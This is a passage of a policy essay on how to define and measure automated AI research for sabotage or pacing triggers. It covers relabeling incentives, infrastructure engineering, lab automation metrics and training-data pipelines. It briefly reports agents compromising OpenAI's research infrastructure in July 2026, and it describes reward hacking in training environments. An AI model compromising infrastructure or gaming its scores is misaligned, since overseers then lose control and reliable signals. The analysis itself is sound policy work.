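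AI's share can also rise because AI does more work, even if people do no less. AI agents are cheap to run, so the laboratory may decide to run many more experiments. If AI does five times as many units of core experiments as before and people go on doing their 20, the share for all five activities rises from 83.5 to 90.4 per cent and the trigger fires, although people have not handed any of their tasks to AI. A rival might still be right to worry about the many extra experiments, but the rule was supposed to measure who does the work.

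A state could avoid this by fixing the weight of each activity in advance, but it would then have to choose a unit. Anjaly Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that safety work at Anthropic used about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic warned that safety research can take a lot of time without much computing. Safety research would therefore count for little on a list weighted by computing power and probably for more on one weighted by staff time.

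### How finely to divide the work

The most detailed public list comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 US occupations by their tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Its entries are too vague to show which activities count as AI research. For example, one task for computer researchers is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly anything an AI engineer does. Epoch therefore listed more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (little or no human involvement).

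Epoch drew up a careful list to track progress, and its "Run" category covers monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters working and keeping the product stable for customers. The list therefore includes some of the consumer-facing work that Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect from sabotage.

Epoch's researchers split a task whenever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. This is sensible for tracking progress, but splitting an entry in a trigger's list can change when the trigger fires. Suppose that the 45 units of chip design that AI does in the invented laboratory are all layout checking, and that people do the other 105. While chip design is a single entry, AI does 30 per cent of it. If a drafter separates layout checking from the rest, AI does all of one entry and none of the other. An any trigger that covers only chip design then fires at once, while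 an all trigger fires only when AI also does all of the harder entry. The share stays at 30 per cent however the drafter divides the work, and I think this is the best argument for a share trigger.

An all trigger has a different weakness, because it might never fire if a task on the list becomes unnecessary. Epoch's researchers give the example of writing a memo with the key takeaways, which AI systems might not need if they have other ways of sharing information. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows which tasks AI has to take over to start an intelligence explosion, and that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

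The level at which a task counts as automated matters as much as the list of tasks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies Epoch's scale to the company's own research, using ratings made by Anthropic's models. Raj reports that in August 2026 Claude had reached level 4, where AI completes most of a task and a person supervises, for 26 per cent of the work. It had reached at least level 3, where AI does large chunks under close direction, for more than 90 per cent, and had not reached level 5 in any measured area. Anthropic would therefore already have crossed a 90 per cent threshold set at level 3, but would be 64 percentage points short of one set at level 4.

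### Relabeling and dilution

A developer can also stay below a threshold by changing how it reports its work, without changing the work itself. In the invented laboratory, AI agents write a lot of code that prepares experiments, and a manager could reasonably classify it as infrastructure. Suppose managers reclassify 50 units of this work, all done by AI. Core experiments then shrink to 150 units, of which AI does 130. AI's share of them falls from 90 to 86.7 per cent, so a trigger that covers only core experiments no longer fires.

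If infrastructure is also on the list, relabeling the 50 units has no effect, because they still count and the share for the two activities together remains 93 per cent. Relabeling helps only when it moves work off the list. A wider list therefore prevents the easiest relabeling, but the work on either side of its new boundary may be just as hard to tell apart.

Relabelling automated work as something other than AI research delays a 90 per cent trigger less than one might expect. If a developer relabels a quarter of its research, all of it automated, the reported share reaches 90 per cent when the true share is 92.5 per cent. If it relabels 42 per cent, the true share is about 94 per cent when the trigger fires. As the developer approaches full automation, it has to relabel more work to stay below the trigger.

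Dilution, which means adding work that people still do, is much more powerful. Suppose AI does all 200 units of core experiments. If managers file 23 units of meetings, purchasing and travel as core experiments, AI's share falls to 89.7 per cent and a 90 per cent trigger does not fire. Once human padding makes up more than a tenth of the reported work, that trigger can never fire, however capable AI systems become.

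An all trigger needs even less padding, since one human task on the list is enough to stop it from firing. Sometimes that task really does limit the pace of research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, and the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. While reviewers read the code properly, it makes sense for an all trigger not to fire. But if they began to approve every change unread, review would no longer slow the research, and the trigger would still not fire.

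### What Chinese firms did at a tax threshold

Tax law offers the best measurements of what happens when a lot of money depends on what counts as research. China's InnoCom programme lets firms that spend enough on research, relative to their sales, pay corporate income tax at 15 per cent. The standard rate for Chinese-owned firms was 33 per cent until 2008, when a reform set it at 25 per cent for all firms. Chen, Liu and colleagues studied tax records from about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021).

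Before the reform, every firm had to spend 5 per cent of its sales on research to qualify for the lower tax rate. Afterwards the requirement was 6 per cent for small firms, 4 per cent for medium ones and 3 per cent for those with sales above 200 million yuan (roughly US$30 million). The lower rate applies to all of a firm's profit once it meets the requirement, and a firm that falls just short gets no reduction. A hypothetical firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, profit of 100 million and research spending of 29 million could therefore save 10 million in tax by reclassifying 1 million yuan of office salaries as research.

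Chen and colleagues first found that in 2011 many firms reported research spending at exactly the level required for their size, with no similar clustering at the levels set for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms, which had their own low tax rates before 2008, began to cluster at 3 per cent only when the reform removed those rates. The clustering shows that firms responded to the rule, but not whether they did more research or only reported more.

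To find out, Chen and colleagues used the fact that Chinese accounting counts research as an administrative expense, alongside office salaries, business travel and equipment. If a firm moves its travel bill into research, its other administrative expenses fall. Chen and colleagues found such a fall right at the threshold in all three size groups. For large firms it was 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to reach the threshold.

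Firms choose whether to join the programme, so these falls alone don't prove cause and effect. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm decides whether to aim for the threshold and, if so, how much to invest and relabel. They fitted it to large firms, which do more than 80 per cent of the research. In the model, relabeling accounts for 24.2 per cent of reported research spending on average, ranging from 4.3 per cent for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3 per cent at the ninetieth. Firms with few good research opportunities relabeled most. The programme also partly achieved its aim, as the median firm that joined raised its real research by about 16 per cent.

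Some of the apparent relabeling may have been honest, since a firm with a tax cut at stake has a reason to find research it had failed to count. Chen and colleagues reran the model assuming that a quarter of the fall in other expenses was genuine, and their main estimates barely changed.

The Chinese firms padded their research spending with ordinary office costs. If a developer padded its research to the same extent with work that people do, a fully automated laboratory would report an automated share of only about 76 per cent. The comparison is loose, because a developer might also use AI for its office work, and then the padding would not lower the share.

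Chen and colleagues also found no sign that firms misreported their sales to reach the line. China's tax authority keeps records of invoices between firms, which makes it hard to invent an expense. Relabeling small amounts cost firms little, but the cost rose steeply as they relabeled more. A developer would probably start by relabeling the work that it could most plausibly file under either category, such as the code that prepares experiments.

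### When research includes all software

The United States has tried a broad category in its tax law. Since 2022, a 2017 law has required American companies to treat all software development as research spending. It also ended immediate deductions for research costs. Dean Dorton's *OBBBA Update IRS Issues Guidance on Research and Experimental Expenditures* explains that companies had to spread the deductions over five years for research in the United States and 15 years for research abroad.

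This was expensive for a software company whose programmers counted as researchers. Suppose it earned a million dollars and spent all of it on those programmers. Under the old treatment it had no taxable profit, but under the new one it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on at least $800,000 that it had already spent.

In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research. Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) notes that the new section still treats spending on "any software" as research, while spending on research abroad must still be deducted over a longer period. The software entry had cost companies money in 2024, but now it let them deduct their domestic programmers' pay at once. Lawmakers reversed the effect of a broad definition without changing the definition. Negotiators would do the same by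 replacing a trigger that requires automation of any listed activity with one that requires automation of all of them.

A clear advantage of the phrase "any software" is that a company and the tax office no longer need to argue about whether a particular program is experimental enough. But Current Federal Tax Developments' *Understanding the OBBBA Research or Experimental Expenditure Procedures for Tax Professionals* lists costs that stay outside the category, including land, depreciable property and the search for mineral deposits. A company that builds a data centre to write software in would thus have some costs inside the category and some outside it.

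The remaining tax gap between domestic and foreign research gives companies a reason to move real work. Grant Thornton's *Full expensing of domestic research* suggests that multinationals might shift activities to the United States or hire contract researchers there. If the list covered only work inside the company, an AI developer could similarly hand its automated infrastructure work to a supplier. This would be harder to call cheating than mislabeling the work, because the work really would have moved, but the developer's next model would benefit just as much.

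### An exemption that grew

Governments also relabel activities, as a dispute over missile defence shows. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. For years American governments read it as banning the development and testing of space-based and mobile systems but allowing research. The exemption for research became useful in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) began looking for new ways to shoot down missiles.

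On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, went much further, saying on television that research, development and testing of systems that used new physical concepts were "approved and authorized by the treaty. Only deployment is foreclosed." The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that a senior official later confirmed this as government policy. Harbour, in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, writes that McFarlane thought the new reading gave the country more latitude in the early stages of SDI.

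The case for it rested on the treaty's definition of ABM systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* (1986) explains that the treaty defined them in terms of the technology known in 1972. Lawyers at the Pentagon and the State Department concluded that it did not cover newer technologies. They also found that American negotiators had proposed a ban on exotic weapons and the Soviets had refused, so their reading was more than a pretext.

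Others in the government had understood the treaty differently. Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, wrote to McFarlane the day after the broadcast. His *ABM Treaty Interpretation* pointed out that until then officials had told Congress and the allies that the bans also covered any component that could substitute for an ABM component, whatever physical principles it used. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, said the new view made the treaty "a dead letter".

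Supporters of SDI wanted the change because research alone was of limited use to them. Another paper, also titled *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, warned that the older reading would turn SDI into an "endless, wasteful research program". An exemption for the early stages of a project seems harmless at first, but pressure to widen it grows as results come in and somebody wants to test them.

The government was slower than its lawyers to act on the broad reading. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which urged Reagan to adopt that reading, says that SDI had so far kept to the restrictive one. The dispute still damaged relations with Moscow, and the Los Angeles Times linked it to the split at the 1986 Reykjavik summit.

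A list of research tasks written in 2026 could become outdated, as the 1972 definition did. If a developer found a way to improve its models without any of the listed tasks, its government could argue, perhaps sincerely, that the threshold didn't apply.

### From tax offices to rival states

The Chinese data are strong evidence that firms will move costs between neighbouring categories when a sharp line makes it worthwhile. There is little reason to think that AI developers would behave better. However, the 24 per cent figure is a poor guide to how much they would relabel, because their situation differs from a taxpayer's in several ways, some of which would increase relabelling and others reduce it.

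The reward for relabeling would be larger, since protection from sabotage is presumably worth more to a developer than a tax cut. When Chen and colleagues simulated a threshold of 6 per cent and lowered the special tax rate from 21 to 10 per cent, the relabeled fraction of research rose by almost ten points. But the penalty for being caught would presumably be larger too, since a rival that discovers false reports may assume the worst about everything else.

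Outsiders would also find relabeling harder to detect. Chen and colleagues could see it because hundreds of thousands of firms faced the same rule and clustered at the same points. There are only a few frontier developers, and a single company reporting 89 per cent would not be proof of relabeling. Tax inspectors can also demand a firm's accounts, whereas evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what Toner and colleagues call patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

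Even invited inspectors face limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A rival government reading the report would not see this evidence, and METR, which did see it, says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

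However, a rival state considering sabotage doesn't have to accept a developer's labels. Unlike a tax office, which must apply the law to the accounts in front of it, the state can rely on its own intelligence. Relabeling would therefore work best where states had agreed to rely on each other's reports. Without such an agreement, it could backfire. Even if a company moved 50 units of work from research to infrastructure for ordinary management reasons, a suspicious rival that noticed could mistake the move for concealment.

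Chen and colleagues find that auditors make relabeling more costly when they concentrate on a few firms than when they spread their effort over every firm that claims a tax credit. This may help, because a rule for a few frontier developers would have the same advantage, though it would also need an auditor both sides trusted. In 2008 China moved the certification of InnoCom firms from local offices of the science ministry to three national bodies, and Chen and colleagues credit the change with better enforcement. The two governments in the ABM dispute had no such body above them, and each decided for itself what the treaty allowed.

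## Infrastructure engineering and ordinary software development

AI agents do a great deal of engineering in AI laboratories and very little planning, so a laboratory looks far more automated when engineering counts as AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's research coding agents by type of work. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what they wrote.

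*Infrastructure engineering* means building and running the systems on which a developer trains, tests and serves its models. Ordinary software development covers a company's other code, such as its phone apps and billing. Toner and colleagues instead distinguish research scientists, who think up hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results, from research engineers, who write the code for an experiment, stop it from crashing, fix bugs and look for efficiency gains. They add that the two roles overlap.

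### What infrastructure engineers build

A frontier model has too many internal numbers for one chip to hold. A *training framework* divides the model and its training data among thousands of chips and combines their results at every step. The chips wait for the slowest one, so a single faulty chip or network link can delay the whole run. The framework also regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model so the run can resume after a failure.

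These details matter a lot at scale. Suppose a failure stops a run every three hours, the framework saves its progress every 30 minutes, and a restart takes 15 minutes. On average, each failure destroys 15 minutes of work and the restart takes another 15, so the chips waste about 17 per cent of their time. If engineers cut the save interval and the restart time to five minutes each, and saving takes almost no time, the waste falls to about 4 per cent. The same chips then do 15 per cent more training, so the next model can be larger for the same money, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

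Other engineers write the low-level routines that control how a chip does arithmetic. A general-purpose routine often leaves part of the chip idle while it waits for numbers to arrive from memory. A better one reorders the work or uses less precise numbers, which speeds up every training run and experiment that uses it. Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve, its system for finding better algorithms, to speed up such routines.

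Scheduling software decides which jobs run on which chips. This is hard because a job that needs a thousand neighbouring chips can't use a thousand free ones scattered around the building. If a better scheduler raises the share of busy chips from 70 to 84 per cent, researchers can run a fifth more experiments on the same chips.

Tools that start experiments, record their settings and compare the results mostly save people time. OpenAI's staff say that coding agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams there held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The number of questions in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to.

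The *serving system* runs finished models for users. Its engineers pack many requests onto each chip and reuse earlier computation where they can, which makes each answer cheaper.

| Work | What the next model gains | Who else gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training frameworks | Cheaper training, and runs too large for older software | Anyone who trains large models with them |
| Low-level chip routines | Cheaper training and experiments | Customers, through cheaper answers |
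| Scheduling | More experiments on the same chips | Every team that shares the cluster |
| Experiment tools | Faster work by researchers and their agents | Few others |
| Serving | Cheaper research agents, and sometimes more chips for experiments | Customers, who are its main purpose |
| Apps, billing, websites | Very little, except through revenue | Customers |

Under the feedback test, the first four rows clearly belong on a list of AI research activities, the last does not, and the serving row is hard to classify.

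### One system for research and products

A company might have 100,000 chips, of which 60,000 answer customers' questions and 40,000 run experiments. If its engineers make serving 25 per cent faster, it can answer the same questions with 48,000 chips and give the other 12,000 to its researchers, who then have 30 per cent more computing power. Those engineers may have done more for the next model than most researchers could, without ever working on a training run. But the company might instead keep the chips where they are, because cheaper answers attract more customers. Whether the serving work helps research therefore depends on how managers decide to use the freed chips.

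This problem used to be smaller, because researchers didn't need the serving system much. Now they work through agents that run on finished models. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000. Faster serving lets a fixed stock of chips run more automated researchers, which drives the software loop in the growth model.

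IFP, a Washington policy institute, faces this difficulty in its proposals for slowing automated AI research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" such research. IFP suggests starting by specifying which automated activities are likely to pose severe risks. Once one of them crosses a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power into safety work, new applications or *inference* (running existing models). That makes sense for chips that serve customers, but an engineer who moves from training to inference may still speed up research by making its AI agents cheaper to run. This matters less in IFP's scheme, which redirects resources, than it would in one that exposes a data centre to attack.

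Epoch AI ran into the same overlap when it drew up its task list. It considered sorting tasks by stage of a model's life, from the first phase of training to inference, but dropped the idea partly because tasks such as writing code for experiments would appear under several stages. Toner and colleagues are inconsistent about maintaining clusters. They include it in the engineering that AI might automate, but elsewhere they put managing hardware outside the core of AI research.

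The staff and their assignments overlap as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* illustrates an engineer's growing responsibility with three assignments: fixing a broken export button, finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and deciding what the team should build next quarter. The button is product work. The network problem could be product work or research, depending on whether customers' messages or training data were clogging the network, and the engineer might not know which until the end of the investigation. An agent with access to the whole code base could fix both in one session.

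Research can depend heavily on systems that would not usually be called research, as an incident at OpenAI showed. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down its container service, which keeps separate tasks in isolated environments during training. It restored the service with heavy restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, though some of the drop came from a deliberate two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release.

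On 7 August OpenAI restricted its newest model, Astra, to more secure environments. Over the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of that fall. Shared infrastructure allowed most of these chips to change purpose within a week, which makes it awkward to draw any boundary based on what chips are for.

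### What the companies count

Two companies have published figures for the automation of their own research. Anthropic describes its figure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, as a prototype. It released the index in September 2026 with two other sets of measurements, which cover how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The share of work at level 4, which Epoch's scale calls "leads", rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

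Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. The denominator is the AI research and development that appears in those records, which could distort the result in either direction. Agents record nearly everything they do, while two engineers who settle a design over lunch may leave no record. But people write most of the discussion on Slack, so work that agents do without discussing it there could get too little attention. The models that made the ratings also had to decide which records describe research before judging who did the work.

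The index measures who does the work but not how much faster it goes. A laboratory could double its research speed while its automated share stayed at 26 per cent, or raise the share and gain no speed because people spend the saved time checking the automated work. The index also leaves out suppliers' work, such as designing chips or running rented data centres.

Anthropic's other figures combine research with engineering. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing "research and engineering" at any moment on its most-used internal platform. An earlier staff survey pooled engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work, most often to fix code errors and understand the company's existing code. The company's best-known figure, that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, is a share of all merged code, which includes product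 features such as an export button.

OpenAI's main figure, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, measures effort. OpenAI divides agents' total running time by eight hours to get workdays, then compares the result with the labour of its research organization. Agents' running time overtook human labour only in June 2026. The human total covers everyone in that organization, because OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member, including people who build research infrastructure or manage projects. It excludes engineers elsewhere in the company, even if their work on the serving system frees chips for experiments.

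| | Anthropic's index | OpenAI's workday ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Work counted | AI research and development, rated from 0 to 5 for automation | Everything the research organization does |
| Denominator | Such work found in internal records | Human workdays in that organization |
| Method | Anthropic's models rate the records | Agents' running time in eight-hour days |
| Left out | Unrecorded work, suppliers, speed | Other departments, some agent use, the value of an agent's day |

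OpenAI also measured how often its agents succeed, using an automated classifier to find tasks with a clear outcome and estimate how long each would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. The company doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures.

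The two headline numbers measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI is far ahead of Anthropic, though a rival government might read them that way. Anthropic's workday ratio, if it published one, might well be above 3.1, and OpenAI's share of AI-led work might be below 26 per cent.

### If all software counts

A boundary could avoid these disputes by counting all software development as research, as American tax law does. Companies would no longer have to decide whether an engineer who repaired the network was doing research. But the automated share would then change with events that have almost nothing to do with AI progress.

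Bun is a program that runs code written in JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. In July 2026, AI agents ported it from the language Zig to Rust, a job of 535,496 lines that took 11 days. This was impressive engineering, but ports suit agents unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do and tests can compare the two. Very little research has such a clear standard of success.

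Suppose AI writes 400,000 of the 500,000 lines of code that a laboratory merges in a quarter, or 80 per cent. If its agents also complete a port of Bun's size, the total rises to 1,035,496 lines and AI's share to 90.3 per cent. The port would set off a trigger at 90 per cent of all code, although translating existing code brings the laboratory no closer to automating its research.

Even Bun has some relevance to AI research. In December 2025, Anthropic bought the company that makes it, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on it. Rust prevents many memory errors that Zig leaves to the programmer, so porting Bun from Zig to Rust might mean fewer crashes for researchers who use Claude Code. The effect is probably tiny, but a definition that included everything with some effect on AI research would have to include the port.

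Counting all software would also bring in many people with no connection to a frontier laboratory. The Next Web reports that Claude Code alone makes 4.5 per cent of all public commits (saved changes to a program) on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. That is about 2.6 million commits a week. They come from hobbyists, universities and banks as well as AI companies, and no government would want growth in this kind of work to bring its rivals closer to sabotage.

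Code volume is a weak measure of progress outside the laboratories too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The gap may be due to people still having to choose what to build, review the code and decide when it is ready, and the download figures suggest that some of the extra releases met no demand. These results cover software in general and may not apply to frontier laboratories, whose staff know the tools better and have more uses for extra code. They are still a good reason not to treat a rise in AI-written code as a rise in research.

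### How statisticians separate research from routine programming

Governments have had to draw a line through software before. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, publishes the *Frascati Manual* (2015), which many national statistics offices use to measure spending on research. An activity has to meet five criteria to count:

- It is *novel*, meaning that it aims at new findings.
- It is *creative*, meaning that it rests on ideas that are not obvious.
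- It is *uncertain*, because nobody can be sure of the outcome, or of the time and money it will take.
- It is *systematic*, with a plan, a budget and records.
- It is *transferable or reproducible*, so that other people can use the results or repeat the work.

Software has its own criteria because much of it looks technical but isn't research. A software project counts only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve an uncertainty systematically. Creating more efficient algorithms with new techniques qualifies, but building business applications with known methods or adding user functions to an existing program does not. Routine debugging is excluded unless it takes place before the end of the development project, so the same kind of fix could count as research during the project and as maintenance afterwards.

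The table applies the criteria to three tasks. The judgments are rough, and a statistician might dispute a few of them.

| Criterion | A new way to divide training among chips | Restarting a crashed training run | Porting Bun to Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Yes | No | Not as a program |
| Creative | Yes | No | A little |
| Uncertain | Yes, it may slow training down | Rarely | Somewhat, in time and cost |
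| Systematic | Yes | Yes, engineers follow a procedure | Yes |
| Transferable or reproducible | Yes | The procedure is, but adds nothing new | Yes |
| Counts as research | Yes | No | No |

The port could qualify as research into AI agents if the people running it planned it as an experiment to find out how well agents handle such a large job, and recorded the results, even though the code would be the same.

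The restart is a bigger problem for anyone using these criteria as a boundary. In the earlier example, quicker restarts and more frequent saves gave the developer 15 per cent more training from the same chips. Under the manual, inventing the faster recovery method might count, but the daily work of using it would not. Moving a training framework onto a new type of chip might also fail for lack of novelty, although it could make the next model much cheaper. The manual measures the production of new knowledge, but a rival state cares about the speed of AI progress, which depends on a lot of work that produces no new knowledge.

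The work that meets the criteria also changes as AI improves. Engineering that was uncertain last year becomes routine once agents do it reliably, and then it stops counting as research. A list based on the *Frascati Manual* could therefore keep losing tasks that AI does reliably and retain those it doesn't. Under a share trigger, AI's share of the listed work might then barely rise while the laboratory automated one task after another.

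The manual is more useful for deciding what to exclude, because it gives good reasons to leave out billing systems, websites and most app features without a separate argument about each. The statisticians who apply it also have decades of practice with borderline cases, and nobody has comparable experience with lists of AI research tasks.

### The case for counting infrastructure

Automating engineering already seems to speed up AI development. METR studied Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the uncertainty range as about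 1.3 to 3 times.

If Anthropic's agents work much as OpenAI's do, they supply a lot of code, fixes and monitoring but very little planning. Most of the AI-driven speedup would then have come from engineering, while people kept choosing the direction. This inference combines data from two companies, so it is weaker than a direct measurement. METR's analysis of bottlenecks might have tested it, but thezvi says Anthropic redacted that part.

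Counting infrastructure also closes the easiest route for relabeling, the one that managers took in the invented laboratory when they filed experiment code there.

One argument for a narrower list is that engineering gives diminishing returns. Merged code per engineer at Anthropic has risen about eightfold since 2024, but METR estimates a speedup of only about twofold. The gap is large, though the periods don't match exactly and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* notes that the real productivity gain behind the extra code is unclear. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest for AI to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the bottlenecks. On this view, automating engineering alone produces only a moderate speedup for a rival to react to.

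I think this reply is a good objection to a trigger that engineering could set off alone, but a much weaker one to putting engineering on a longer list. If the trigger requires AI to do every listed activity, adding engineering would barely delay it as long as AI masters engineering before it masters choosing experiments, and IFP's evidence also suggests that order. Adding engineering would remove a convenient place to hide research and have almost no drawbacks.

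### The case for leaving it out

The objection that any broad list threatens ordinary industry applies strongly to infrastructure, because cloud companies and banks also need job schedulers, and engineers who can restart a crashed job at night. A state that listed this work would alarm its own companies, which are automating the same tasks.

A rule can separate AI infrastructure engineering from ordinary software development by the system the work supports. It could cover engineering on the clusters where a frontier developer trains models, runs experiments or hosts its research agents. Work on a bank's scheduler would then fall outside the rule, even if the frontier developer used the same program. This narrows the rule a great deal, but applying it requires knowing what a cluster is being used for, which can change quickly, as when OpenAI's chips changed use within a week.

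A second objection is that counting engineering could cause false alarms. Engineering is where AI does best, so under a trigger that fires when AI takes over any one activity, a rival could claim a right to respond while people still controlled every important decision. A share trigger that weighted engineering heavily could have the same effect. Critics of a broad list may reasonably prefer to wait until AI systems start choosing the experiments, which involves what IFP calls research taste.

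Waiting until AI chooses the experiments, or until research is fully automated, could mean acting too late. Anthropic has described a scenario in which efficiency keeps growing and people keep control of the direction. The Decoder reports that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 in this scenario. Neither condition would ever be met there, because the 100 people would still be making the choices, but their rivals would face a company with a hundred to a thousand times as much labour per employee. Of these rules, only a trigger based on the automated share of the work, with engineering included, would detect the change.

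Any rule that includes infrastructure would have to exclude physical work. Otherwise, if the threshold required all the work to be automated, one technician who replaces failed chips could indefinitely prevent it from being met. Eth and Davidson avoid this by considering only remote work.

The serving system would need its own rule, such as counting work on it in proportion to the share of serving chips that research agents use. In the imagined company, if research agents ran on 12,000 of the 48,000 serving chips, a quarter of the work on the serving system would count as AI research. The company could lower that share by adding chips to serve more customers, even if its research agents kept all their chips and every improvement to the system still made them cheaper to run.

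## Making training data

A developer can improve a model by giving it better training data, without changing its design or training code. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names data, computing power and algorithms as the main drivers of AI progress, and includes reviews of training data among 28 ways to check that developers obey research restrictions. Yet data work often doesn't look like research. People filter web pages, grade answers and build copies of office programs for models to practise in, and outside firms do much of this work.

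### How data feeds a model

During *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection. *Post-training* comes next and consists mainly of *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

| Kind of work | What it produces | How the model learns from it |
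|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Articles, code and explanations from a model | Prediction or imitation |
| Model grading | Scores for answers, often against a written rubric | Training favours answers with high scores |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers, ideally with its reasoning | A weaker model imitates them |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | A task, a place to attempt it and an automatic score | Practice |
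| Human labeling | Worked examples, rubrics, choices between two answers | Imitation, or a standard for automatic graders |
| Records of use | Conversations, code edits, office documents | Examples, and raw material for new tasks |

Distillation and synthetic data overlap as categories. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that "synthetic data" is a better general name for what people call distillation, since a developer collects a stronger model's output and trains its own model to predict it.

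Training on that output can greatly improve a model. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to solve school arithmetic problems. It solved 0.76 per cent of them before training and 3.43 per cent after training on questions with their final answers. After training on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, it solved between 52 and 55 per cent. On a harder set of mathematics problems, it solved 11 per cent after training on final answers alone and between 12 and 16 per cent after training on worked solutions, so distillation doesn't transfer every skill equally well.

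### One loop, from task to training

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing software. The model plants a bug in a working program and writes tests that the broken program fails. It then tries to repair the program, say 64 times, and a script runs the tests and scores each attempt 1 or 0.

The training algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average. If 16 of the 64 pass, the average is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The improved model then writes the next batch of tasks.

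If all 64 attempts pass, or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. The tasks therefore have to get harder as the model improves. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, and several wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. One suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent.

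Models can now make that adjustment themselves. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a language model writes harder, easier or different versions of existing tasks, based on how the model in training performs on them. Training Qwen 3.5 35B, an open model, on 100 environments produced this way raised its pass rate from 40.0 to 49.2 per cent on one set of command-line tasks and from 23.0 to 29.4 per cent on another. The training algorithm was standard, so a list that covered only new algorithms would have missed the whole gain.

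Writing the environments was also cheap. Each of the four methods in the study used fewer than three million tokens (fragments of text) to produce 100 environments, which would cost less than $75 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. Barber and Denain's interviewees said outside firms usually charge $200 to $2,000 per task, or $20,000 to $200,000 for a hundred. The commercial tasks may well be better, and neither price includes the computing power for training.

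Planting one more bug by an established method is production, and it would fail the novelty criterion that statisticians use to identify research. The research was finding out whether repairing artificial bugs teaches a model to repair real ones, and whether a high score means that the model has done the job. The second question is hard because models can score well by cheating. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a model might look up the correct repair in later versions of the same program, and interviewees consistently ranked resistance to such *reward hacking* as the most important quality of a training environment.

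The research in this loop is therefore choosing what the model should practise and designing the score. But that division is as unstable as the line the *Frascati Manual* draws within engineering, because researchers chose the next task themselves until methods like the one in *Envs-FORGE* made that choice a step in the pipeline.

### Bounded and open-ended loops

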